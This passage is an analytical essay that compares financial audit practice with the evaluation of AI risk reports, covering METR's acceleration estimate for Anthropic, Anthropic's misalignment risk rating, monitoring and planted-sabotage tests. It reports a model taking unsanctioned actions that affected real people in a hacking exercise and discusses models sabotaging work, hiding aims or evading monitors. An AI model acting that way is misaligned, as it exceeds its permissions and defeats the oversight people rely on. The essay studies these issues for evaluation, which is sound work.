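Standard setters have acknowledged the problem more readily than they have adopted the proposed solution. Guidance to the older version of ISA 540 said that a range would ordinarily be narrow enough if it was no wider than performance materiality, the international name for the lower threshold auditors use in their detailed work. It conceded that this might be impossible in some industries. Guidance to the revised standard accepts that a range may be several times materiality and says that the company's disclosures about the uncertainty then matter more. The revised standard also requires an auditor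 who builds a range to gather evidence about those disclosures. *AS 2501* sets no maximum width for a range.

That seems more honest than a limit auditors could meet only by pretending to know more than they do. It also means that auditors can accept a figure when they would have accepted others tens of millions of dollars away from it.

### Moving to the favorable edge

If every value in a range is acceptable, a company can choose the one it likes best. JPMorgan's traders did this across a large portfolio during the "London Whale" losses of 2012.

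The traders worked in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office and held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. The portfolio's net size reached about $157 billion by the end of March 2012. Dealers quoted a range for each contract, from their buying price to their selling price. The office had generally valued its positions near the middle of that range.

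The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013) found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* that, as losses grew in early 2012, the traders began choosing prices on the side of the dealers' range that made the losses look smaller. Most of the prices were still inside or close to the range, so each looked defensible. By March 16, one trader's spreadsheet showed a total difference of $432 million from the midpoints.

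In May, the bank's own review put the difference between the office's values and midpoint prices at $512 million at the end of March. The office had reported losses of $719 million for the quarter; at midpoint prices, they would have been about $1.2 billion. The review still accepted the office's values as consistent with industry practice. JPMorgan restated its first-quarter results in July, after recorded calls and other evidence cast doubt on whether the traders had valued the positions in good faith. The restatement cut income by $660 million before tax and $459 million after tax. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

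Companies' quarterly accounts are not audited, so this was mainly a failure by the bank's own checkers. They tested whether a price was too far from the market, but they also needed to test whether the prices leaned in the same direction.

The PCAOB requires auditors to evaluate bias in estimates individually and in aggregate, including bias that builds up through a series of changes. Under *AS 2810*, they should also be suspicious if a company's estimates were clustered at one end of their ranges last year and at the other end this year. If ten unrelated estimates were each equally likely to fall on either side of the auditor's best figure, all ten would favor the company about one time in a thousand. But real estimates are seldom unrelated. A single cautious or optimistic view of the economy could push them all the same way, so a cluster is a reason to ask questions rather than proof of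 bias.

An evaluator of AI models could keep a similar tally. A risk report contains many judgments, such as how to read a survey, which test runs to exclude and how close a model is to a threshold. Each may be reasonable on its own, so an evaluator who reviews only one claim cannot tell whether nearly all of them make the model look safer. Recording where each of the developer's choices fell would reveal that pattern.

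### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

Most AI safety findings have no unit for expressing a range. METR's November 2026 study of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic is a useful exception, because its question was how many times faster the company was improving its models than before.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In auditing terms, METR built an independent estimate largely from the company's data. An auditor in that position would have to test the data, but METR could not rerun the models'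 benchmarks without access to the models.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. Its main estimate is that the later pace is 1.9 times the earlier one.

METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around that figure. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. It therefore understates the real uncertainty.

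A second range shows how much the estimate depends on the method. An index has to put easy and hard tasks on one scale, and the size of a model's improvement depends partly on how difficult the tasks are assumed to be. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so METR could not rule out the extremes by fit alone.

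The estimate also depends on the choice of models, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the lower figure is less informative about Anthropic.

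Adding Anthropic's newest unreleased models instead raises the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For METR, those models also made a lasting change in pace, rather than a single jump, more plausible, though a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may make the later rise look steeper than it was.

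The two can also be combined. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader redrew METR's graph and found that a large jump with the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, matched the points quite well. This was an informal exercise, with an AI model drawing the lines, but it illustrates that several shapes fit when only a few models have been released or built since October 2025.

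METR then made an overall judgment using all its evidence, including much that Anthropic did not let it publish. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

| Basis | Low | Central | High |
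|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the models' scores | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Different assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 | – | 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | – | 1.4 | – |
| METR's overall judgment | 1.3 | about 2 | 3 |

An auditor would treat these rows as different kinds of range. The first reports a statistical calculation, and the second shows what happens when the analyst makes other choices. The last is closest to an auditor's range, because it reflects a view about which values the evidence as a whole supports. But "would not be surprised by" is a looser test than "supported by sufficient appropriate evidence," so an auditor might have to exclude some values that METR included.

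Estimating how much of the acceleration comes from AI requires a separate judgment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest.

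Faster progress is also easy to confuse with more productive staff. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The two numbers may still be compatible, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Suppose better ideas and more computing power each contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four while computing power still contributes one, ideas have to contribute three. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, if labor and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery without more experiments takes nine (3²) times as much effective labor. Cotra's own range is about four to nine times at the start, and perhaps ten times by now because good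 ideas get harder to find. The calculation depends heavily on how much labor and computing power each contribute, so it cannot confirm METR's estimate. But it shows why an employee survey reporting doubled productivity would be no evidence that a company's progress had doubled.

### When the range straddles the line

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company meets it if it sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the baseline pace, and automated research is plausibly a substantial part of the reason. The acceleration must also seem likely to grow if the trend continues (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

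In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators, a measure meant to detect acceleration early, implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

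Under the auditor's range test, a claim of 1.97 is not a misstatement, because it lies inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A claim of 2.03 would also pass. An evaluator can use the test to reject a figure that the evidence doesn't support, but not to choose between two supported figures, even when only one of them triggers new duties.

The same thing can happen in finance. Suppose the fund's lender can demand its money back if the loan portfolio is worth less than $500 million. The managers book it at $509 million, and the auditor's range is $450 million to $560 million. The figure passes, although the evidence also supports many values at which the fund would be in breach. Under SEC staff guidance from 1999, even a small misstatement can be material if it hides a breach of a loan agreement. That helps when the auditor has found an error, but here the auditor has only a range.

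More evidence could narrow the range. Each new model adds a data point to Anthropic's recent trend, and after another year METR would have a much better estimate of the slope. But a threshold is meant to trigger safeguards before they are needed, and faster research shows up in test scores only after it has produced a model. A company that waits until the whole range is past the threshold may act a generation of models too late.

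The alternative is to decide in advance whether the developer gets the benefit of the doubt when the interval includes the threshold. If Anthropic had to act only once the whole interval was above 2, METR's figures would not require action, because the low end is 1.5. If it had to act unless the whole interval was below 2, the same figures would require action, because the high end is above 2.

A rule between these extremes depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If we treat METR's interval as a rough bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Acting then makes sense if missing a real crossing would be more than one and a half times as harmful as a false alarm. The 40% is only illustrative, because it ignores uncertainty about methods, and METR's overall judgment of "about twice" suggests closer to even odds.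 But the exact percentage hardly matters if one believes that a missed crossing could contribute to a catastrophe.

A developer could also set the trigger below the level that worries it, much as a lender leaves a margin in a loan agreement. With a trigger at 1.5, METR's main statistical interval would have been at or above it. Some of METR's alternative analyses would still have fallen below, so a margin reduces the problem but does not remove it.

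People also have to agree on the baseline pace they divide by. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. METR's 1.9 uses the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest stretch without AI help was 10% quicker than that average, the estimate falls to about 1.7. A clearer definition of the baseline could settle this part of the disagreement.

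METR found only that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, the date the August report covered. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, read the published report in November and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The two views are compatible because METR's later study used data that ran into October.

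Anthropic's own position changed quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 2 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5. On November 9, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

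These statements are consistent because the policy covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it observes. Anthropic could therefore act while the measured range still included values above and below 2, which is the cautious response to that uncertainty. But this meant relying on a forecast, which is harder to check than the disputed measurement it replaced. An auditor could later compare a forecast with what happened, but Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

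## Turning a forecast into a yes-or-no call

Every year auditors forecast whether their clients will survive, and they have to turn each forecast into a yes or a no, because the published report either contains a going-concern warning or doesn't. Bankruptcies are public, so researchers can count how often auditors were wrong. Evaluators who rate the risk from an AI model as "low" also reduce a forecast to a label, but they have almost no outcomes to check it against.

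### The going-concern procedure

A hypothetical furniture chain has lost money for three years and has to repay a $200 million loan in February 2028. Its accounts run to December 31, 2026, and it publishes them on March 15, 2027.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2415 ARM Amendment*, which applies to fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2017, a US auditor relies on ordinary audit work to reveal warning signs and does not have to design special tests for them. Here, three years of losses would be enough reason to look at management's plans.

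The managers say they will refinance the loan and sell a warehouse. The auditor concentrates on the plans the company can't do without. A bank's signed commitment is good evidence for the refinancing, but a friendly letter isn't. If doubt remains, the auditor checks that the accounts explain the problem. The warning paragraph must use the words "substantial doubt," and the auditor may not soften it with a condition such as "if the company fails to refinance."

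US rules oddly require managers to look further ahead than auditors, and the loan falls due after the auditor's period ends but before the managers' does. Managers have to look one year ahead from the day they issue the accounts, as the Center for Audit Quality's *Going Concern Management and Auditor Responsibilities* (2020) explains, so the chain's managers must look as far as March 15, 2028. The auditor's own test under AS 2415 covers at most a year from the date of the accounts, which ends on December 31, 2027. The auditor would still come across the loan, because checking the company's disclosures includes assessing management's evaluation.

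The two tests also use different standards of doubt. Under US accounting rules, managers ask whether it is probable that the company will be unable to pay its debts. The PCAOB attaches no probability to the auditor's "substantial doubt." When the accounting rule changed in 2014, PCAOB staff told auditors to keep using the existing audit standard to decide what goes in their report, according to the Journal of Accountancy. An auditor and management can therefore reach different answers without either breaking a rule. The PCAOB has since opened a project to consider revising AS 2415, partly because of the duties accounting rules now place on managers.

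The IAASB's new international standard, *ISA 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025), first applies to the 2027 accounts of companies that report on a calendar year, and the first audit reports under it will appear in early 2028. Audits of earlier accounts follow the older version.

Under the new version, the auditor must evaluate management's assessment in every audit, even when there are no warning signs. The assessment must cover at least twelve months from the day the company approves its accounts, instead of from the date of the accounts. If this rule already applied to the furniture chain, the loan would fall inside the period. The auditor then decides whether there is a "material uncertainty," meaning that the possible trouble is likely and serious enough that readers need to know about it.

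| Auditor's conclusion | US report under AS 2415 | International report under the new standard |
|---|---|---|
| No serious doubt | Need not mention going concern | States that the auditor identified no material uncertainty |
| A close call at a listed company, resolved in its favor | Need not mention going concern | Also describes how the auditor evaluated management's assessment |
| Serious doubt, properly explained in the accounts | Favorable opinion with a warning paragraph | Favorable opinion with a separate section on the material uncertainty |
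| Serious doubt, poorly explained in the accounts | Qualified or adverse opinion | Qualified or adverse opinion |

A qualified opinion accepts the accounts except for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion rejects them. The most useful addition is the extra description of close calls, which the IAASB limits to listed companies whose managers made significant judgments in concluding that there was no material uncertainty. Investors in those companies will learn that the conclusion was not clear-cut. Under the US standard, a company that barely passed can get the same report as one that was never in doubt.

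### How often the warning is right

Auditors can fail to warn about a company that goes bankrupt, or they can warn about one that survives. *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (Carson et al., 2013), a review of the research, found that both mistakes are common. Roughly 40% to 50% of the US public companies that went bankrupt had received no warning in their last audit report. About 80% to 90% of companies that received a warning did not fail in the following year.

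Later work suggests that the first figure varies over time. Geiger, Raghunandan and Riccardi (2014), in *The Global Financial Crisis*, found that after the crisis began, US auditors became more likely to issue warnings about companies that later went bankrupt. In Britain, the University of Sheffield's Audit Reform Lab reported in 2024 that auditors had given no warning before about three quarters of some 250 collapses of listed companies between 2010 and 2022. The British and US percentages are not directly comparable, because the researchers studied different kinds of companies and defined failure differently.

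These figures sound damning, but they depend heavily on how rare failure is. In an invented group of 10,000 companies, suppose 100 fail within a year. Auditors warn about half of those and about 450 of the survivors:

| | Fail | Survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| No warning | 50 | 9,450 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only one warning in ten is followed by failure, even though the auditors wrongly warned fewer than 5% of the healthy companies. There are so many healthy companies that this small error rate produces most of the warnings. The warnings are still informative, because a company that receives one has a 10% chance of failing, which is 19 times the risk of about 0.5% for a company that doesn't.

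Overall accuracy would be a poor way to score these auditors. They were right about 95% of the companies, but an auditor who never issued a warning would have been right about 99%.

Auditors could catch more failures by warning more often. Suppose they issue 500 more warnings, and 20 of those go to companies that fail. The other 480 go to companies that survive, so the extra warnings are worthwhile only if missing a failure does more than 24 times as much harm as a needless warning. Investors and company directors are unlikely to agree on how much worse a missed failure is, and AS 2415 doesn't specify a ratio.

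A warning isn't necessarily wrong just because the company survived. If an auditor warns ten companies that each have a one-in-ten chance of failing, about nine should survive. Some companies survive because the warning prompted the board to sell a division or raise new money. Others restructure their debts, which can hurt investors without counting as bankruptcy in the research.

A better question is whether auditors' going concern opinions help predict defaults beyond what a formula can do alone. Gutierrez, Krupa and colleagues (2020), in *Do Going Concern Opinions Provide Incremental Information to Predict Corporate Defaults?*, compared the opinions with statistical models built from accounting and market data and found that the opinions add some information. That is a modest result for a judgment made with inside access, but researchers could establish it only because they had many defaults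 to study.

### Whether a warning causes the failure

Auditors and company directors have long worried that a going-concern warning could bring about the failure it predicts. Many loan agreements require the borrower to deliver audited accounts without such a warning, so the warning can put the company in default. Suppliers may ask for cash up front, and the furniture chain's customers may stop paying deposits on sofas if they read that the chain might close.

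Some evidence suggests that warnings do harm. Menon and Williams (2010), in *Investor Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports*, found that share prices fell when companies disclosed a first warning, and fell more when the auditor mentioned trouble getting finance. In a study of Belgian companies, Vanstraelen (2003) found that a warning increased the probability of bankruptcy.

But companies that receive warnings are already in worse shape, and the auditor often knows things about them that researchers can't see in the accounts. A researcher who matches two companies on debt and profit may be comparing one whose bank has privately refused it a loan with one whose bank has agreed to lend. The first company would be more likely to fail even if nobody read its audit report. Citron and Taffler (2001), in *Ethical Behaviour in the U.K. Audit Profession*, found no sign of a self-fulfilling effect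 among British companies.

In *Prediction Versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions*, Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the effect of the warning from the auditor's private information. They estimated that a warning raised the probability of bankruptcy by less than one percentage point. An increase of that size would account for fewer than five of the 50 failures among warned companies in the invented example. The effect is probably real for some companies, but it explains only a small part of why warned companies fail more often.

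Banks are likely to be an exception, because their depositors can leave in a day.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Carillion

KPMG's audit report on Silicon Valley Bank's parent company, signed on February 24, 2023, contained no going-concern warning. Regulators closed the bank two weeks later, on March 10.

The accounts that KPMG had just audited showed the bank's main weakness. The bank held about $91 billion of bonds, which it could report at roughly what it had paid because it intended to keep them until they matured. Interest rates had since risen, and the accounts disclosed that the bonds' market value was about $15 billion lower. Shareholders' equity was about $16 billion, so if the bank had to sell the bonds, it would lose nearly all of its capital.

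KPMG and anyone who read the notes therefore knew about the losses, but nobody knew whether depositors would force the bank to sell the bonds. The bank's shares closed at about $268 on March 8, so investors with the same figures weren't expecting a collapse either. Later that day, the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and wanted to raise capital. The next day, depositors withdrew $42 billion.

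In its review, published that April, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers for failing to manage basic interest-rate and liquidity risks, and its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. The Fed did not set out to judge the audit in its review. KPMG said it stood by its work.

It is hard to say whether KPMG should have given a warning. A careful auditor could have put the chance of a run within the year at a few percent, seen that the bank could still borrow against its bonds, and concluded that there was no substantial doubt. Another could have looked at $15 billion of losses, $16 billion of equity and many uninsured depositors from the same industry, and concluded that there was. A warning would also very probably have started the run. Readers could not tell from the US report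 which considerations KPMG had weighed. The only especially difficult area it highlighted was the bank's estimate of its loan losses.

Carillion is an easier case. KPMG signed the British construction and outsourcing company's 2016 accounts on March 1, 2017, without a going-concern warning. In July, Carillion announced that it would write down its contracts by £845 million. It went into liquidation the following January with £29 million in cash and liabilities of nearly £7 billion.

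There had been no sudden run on Carillion. In October 2023, the FRC fined KPMG £21 million over its audits of the company. It found that the auditors had failed to respond to numerous signs that Carillion's core operations were losing money and that it relied on unsustainable short-term measures to support its cash flow. They had also failed to challenge management's estimates properly, even when the estimates looked unreasonable. The auditors had failed to do the work, and that would have been true even if a lender had rescued Carillion in December 2017.

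In both cases, a company that had received no warning failed within a year. A simple tally would count them the same way, although only Carillion's auditors were found to have ignored the evidence. So regulators have to examine how the auditor reached the answer as well as what happened next.

### From "very low" to "low"

In its second risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low." This is the risk that a model with access to an organization's systems uses that access to manipulate or sabotage the organization in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. The rating covers models as of July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model. Anthropic noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low."

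The underlying change was more gradual than the change in label. In an earlier report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic had already called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models," and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. A reader who followed only the label would have missed that increase, much as a reader of US audit reports misses a company's move from healthy to borderline.

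For naturally arising misalignment, the argument behind the rating rests on roughly three conditions for a catastrophe. A model would have to have harmful aims, act on them in a way that could cause severe damage, and get past the people and software meant to stop it. Anthropic argues about each condition separately for misalignment it knows about, kinds that appear only in certain situations, and kinds that are present everywhere but hidden.

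Part of the case for safeguards also depends on several steps all holding. Anthropic expects that a model trying to do serious damage would usually need several attempts, that some of them would happen where monitoring software covers them, that the software would detect at least one, and that staff would then act in time. Anthropic doesn't give a probability for each step. If each had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, all four would hold only about 66% of the time.

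Most of the argument also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without getting caught. Anthropic has seen no model secretly pursuing a harmful plan, but this is reassuring only if such a model would have struggled to hide its plan. Similarly, bank statements that an auditor gets from the client instead of the bank are useful evidence only if the client couldn't easily have forged them.

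METR published its review of this section on October 20. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but Jurkovic and colleagues based that guess mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

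A reviewer who can ask questions has a better chance of finding out what a document leaves out. In March, when METR (2026) reviewed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work, it received answers to more than two dozen questions as well as passages missing from the public report. For a later review, METR had access only to Anthropic's internal report, and it describes that review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had hired METR before announcing broader access for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's prepublication check.

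A financial auditor would find METR's position awkward, because an auditor can't give a favorable opinion on accounts that are probably right if the company hasn't properly established why. METR could publish a best guess alongside its criticism, which offers less comfort than reasonable assurance but more information than a refusal to answer. However, readers may remember that METR agreed and forget the criticism.

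The reason for agreeing also affects how long the agreement will last. If the risk is low because reliable safeguards would catch a misaligned model, a somewhat better model may not change much. But if it is low because the models can't yet do the damage, each new model weakens the argument. Similarly, if a company is solvent only until its loan comes due, an auditor would want to know the date. METR's "low" applied to models that Anthropic had in mid-July, and developers have released several stronger ones since.

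### What twenty quiet releases would prove

AI evaluators may not be able to learn from experience as auditors have, because even a long run of releases without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose developers release 20 models, an evaluator rates each one low-risk, and no catastrophe follows. If every release had the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and the releases were independent, the chance of no catastrophe would be (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance is at least 5% for any *p* up to about 14%.

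After 20 releases without a catastrophe, evaluators still can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that about one release in seven would cause one. No reasonable person would call that risk low. To bring the upper limit on that risk down to 1%, evaluators would need 299 releases without a catastrophe, and to bring it down to 0.1%, they would need almost 3,000.

The evidence is even weaker than this, because the releases aren't independent. A developer's models share training methods, data and monitoring software, and often a blind spot. If 20 models from four closely related families count as only four independent trials, the upper limit rises to about 53%. Newer models are also more capable than older ones, so the absence of catastrophes from models that couldn't have caused one is little evidence about a model that could.

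The record also can't show which evaluator to trust. Suppose one evaluator puts the risk of an incident at 0.1% per release and another puts it at 2%. The chance of seeing no incidents in 20 independent releases is 98% if the first is right and 67% if the second is. After such a run, someone who began with equal confidence in both should favor the first by only about 60–40, even though the two differ by a factor of 20 on the most important number in the report. If two auditors disagreed by the same factor about 1,000 companies, with one predicting five failures and the other 100, a year would normally be enough to find out who was closer.

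Warnings also make it harder to tell which forecasts were right. A developer that hears its model is dangerous may delay the release or add safeguards. If nothing then goes wrong, the warning looks like a false alarm even if it prevented the harm. Auditors have the same problem when a warning prompts a rescue, but they have enough other cases to learn from.

Some failures may never be noticed. A model that quietly did poor work on safety research would produce a disappointing experiment, which is a common result even when the model is not at fault. Safeguards can also be missing without any visible consequence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that report for a security audience, points out that Anthropic revised its view of one chemical and biological risk after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous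 requests. During those months the protection was weaker than Anthropic believed, yet anyone scoring the original judgment by its visible outcome could have marked it correct.

No one wants the catastrophes that would provide better data. The hypothetical calculation about extra going-concern warnings also comes out very differently for AI evaluations, because a missed catastrophe could be millions of times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This is a reason to warn even when the probability of catastrophe is low, though such warnings will nearly always seem wrong afterward.

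### Predictions that evaluators could score

Evaluators can still test themselves on events that happen more often than catastrophes, but it is hard to find events that bear on the risk and that everyone can recognize when they occur. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers' current claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra wants outside investigators to turn the important questions into concrete hypotheses and then look for evidence in many different ways. For example, "The monitor will flag at least 80 of these 100 planted cases" is a more useful hypothesis than "Monitoring is likely to catch a misaligned model" because a test could soon prove it wrong.

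Monitoring is the best place to start, because METR doubted it and Anthropic's argument depends on it. An evaluator could hide examples of sabotage among ordinary records and predict how many the monitor will find. Anthropic's wider scan for unauthorized access, which flagged 9.2 million records for closer review by Claude, found all four incidents the company already knew about. That is some evidence that the search works, but not enough, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. A few hundred planted cases would give a much better estimate of how much the monitor catches, as long as its designer didn't choose them.

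Evaluators could also predict how often models will take smaller-scale harmful actions. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise 43 times, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. In nine runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. A reviewer's prediction of fewer than one in a hundred would have been far too low.

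A count like this needs a fixed number of runs and a fixed definition of an incident. Otherwise, a developer can report fewer incidents by searching less carefully, and so look safer than one that searches thoroughly. The test also has to resemble the setting that matters, because the incident rate in a hacking exercise without safeguards is a poor guide to how often a released model would do the same thing to a customer.

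METR based its agreement on what the models couldn't do, so an evaluator should be able to predict how long those limits will last. The evaluator could name tasks that a model would have to complete to cause serious damage, such as running copies of itself unnoticed for a week, and give a probability that the next model will complete them in a controlled test. If the model succeeds, the evaluator learns that the forecast was too optimistic and that one reason for the "low" rating no longer holds.

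A simple score for repeated forecasts is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. Lower scores are better. An evaluator who gives something a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Scores from a few dozen forecasts would reveal an evaluator who is habitually too confident, which a single yes-or-no rating can't do.

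Disclosures can settle other predictions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz highlights an item about unmonitored agents with unrestricted permissions and access to sensitive resources. Before seeing a developer's internal records, a reviewer could write down how many such cases they expect to find. METR expects different terms for its future work with Anthropic. If those terms bring better access, METR could use the public report to predict what the private evidence will show, then publish how accurate its predictions were, as far as confidentiality allows. That would help show how much readers should trust reviews by people with less access.

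The closest substitute for a real outcome is a model with a known problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. Developers could test a whole risk report the same way by giving reviewers the evidence from a safe model and from a deliberately compromised one without saying which was which. If the reviewers rated the risk from both as "low," METR's doubt that the method would detect a higher risk would be justified.

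A method could pass that test and still fail on a problem nobody thought to plant. Researchers know how to build models that misbehave in ways they have imagined, but a naturally misaligned model might hide its aims better or in a different place. Small incidents have a similar limit, since a model that makes reckless mistakes while trying to finish a task may have little in common with one waiting for a good opportunity. Success on these predictions would be a reason to trust an evaluator's judgment about monitoring, capabilities and everyday misbehavior. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from that success would still require an argument that no outcome has yet tested.

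## Making different evaluators judge alike

Outcomes will rarely show which AI evaluator judged well, so people who rely on evaluations need other signs of quality. One is whether different evaluators reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If they don't, a developer may be able to get a more favorable result just by hiring a different evaluator.

Accountants and auditors have used both rules and principles to make their judgments more alike. Under a principle, a company that leases an aircraft might have to treat the lease as a purchase if it transfers nearly all the risks and benefits of ownership. For decades, US accounting rules also included numerical tests, one of which treated a lease as a purchase if the payments were worth at least 90% of the aircraft's value. Two accountants looking at a lease with payments worth 89% would get the same answer from that test, but they might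 disagree about how the principle applies. However, companies could ask their lawyers to design leases that fell just below the 90% threshold.

Auditors also use decision aids, such as checklists and formulas, so that everyone follows the same steps. Training gives people practice on the same cases, and certification tests whether they know enough to do the work.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which two people give the same answer. It can be misleading, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this chance agreement.

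Suppose two graders each read the same 100 transcripts of an AI model's behavior and flag the ones that look deceptive:

| | Grader B flags | Grader B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A flags | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Grader A clears | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 80 of the 100 transcripts, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each grader flags 30% of the transcripts. If they flagged transcripts at random at that rate, both would flag 9% (0.3 × 0.3) and both would clear 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree on 58% by chance.

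kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The graders' agreement was about halfway between chance (a kappa of 0) and perfect (a kappa of 1). Researchers often call a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate," following a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977 and admitted was arbitrary.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when the behavior is rare. Suppose two graders read 1,000 transcripts and each flags ten, but only five are the same. They agree on 99% of the transcripts, but kappa is only about 0.49 because each grader passed half of the transcripts the other flagged.

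Graders can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Suppose 40 of the 100 transcripts are deceptive, but the graders follow instructions to count only outright lies. Both flag the same 20 transcripts and clear the other 80, including 20 in which the model misled the user by leaving something out. Their kappa is 1, but they have missed half of the deceptive transcripts.

### How well graders of AI behavior agree

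People agree most about what they can see in the text. *WildGuard* (Han et al., 2024) had three people label each item in a set of prompts and model responses. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.72 on whether the model had refused the request but only 0.50 on whether the response was harmful, which depends on what a reader could do with it.

Most evaluators now use AI models for much of their grading, because nobody can read millions of transcripts. When Anthropic released Bloom, a tool for testing model behavior, in December 2025, it compared 11 models' scores with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the uncertainty range for the 0.86 is roughly 0.75 to 0.92, so Opus may not be the better grader. Correlation also ignores consistent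 differences in scoring that kappa would count as disagreement. A model that scored every transcript two points too low would correlate perfectly with the human grader, but it could put many bad transcripts below the score at which anyone looks at them.

Agreement between two AI graders is weaker evidence that a grade is correct than it seems, because both models can make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests. An evaluator who uses a second model to check the first may therefore miss the errors they share.

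### Experiments on auditors

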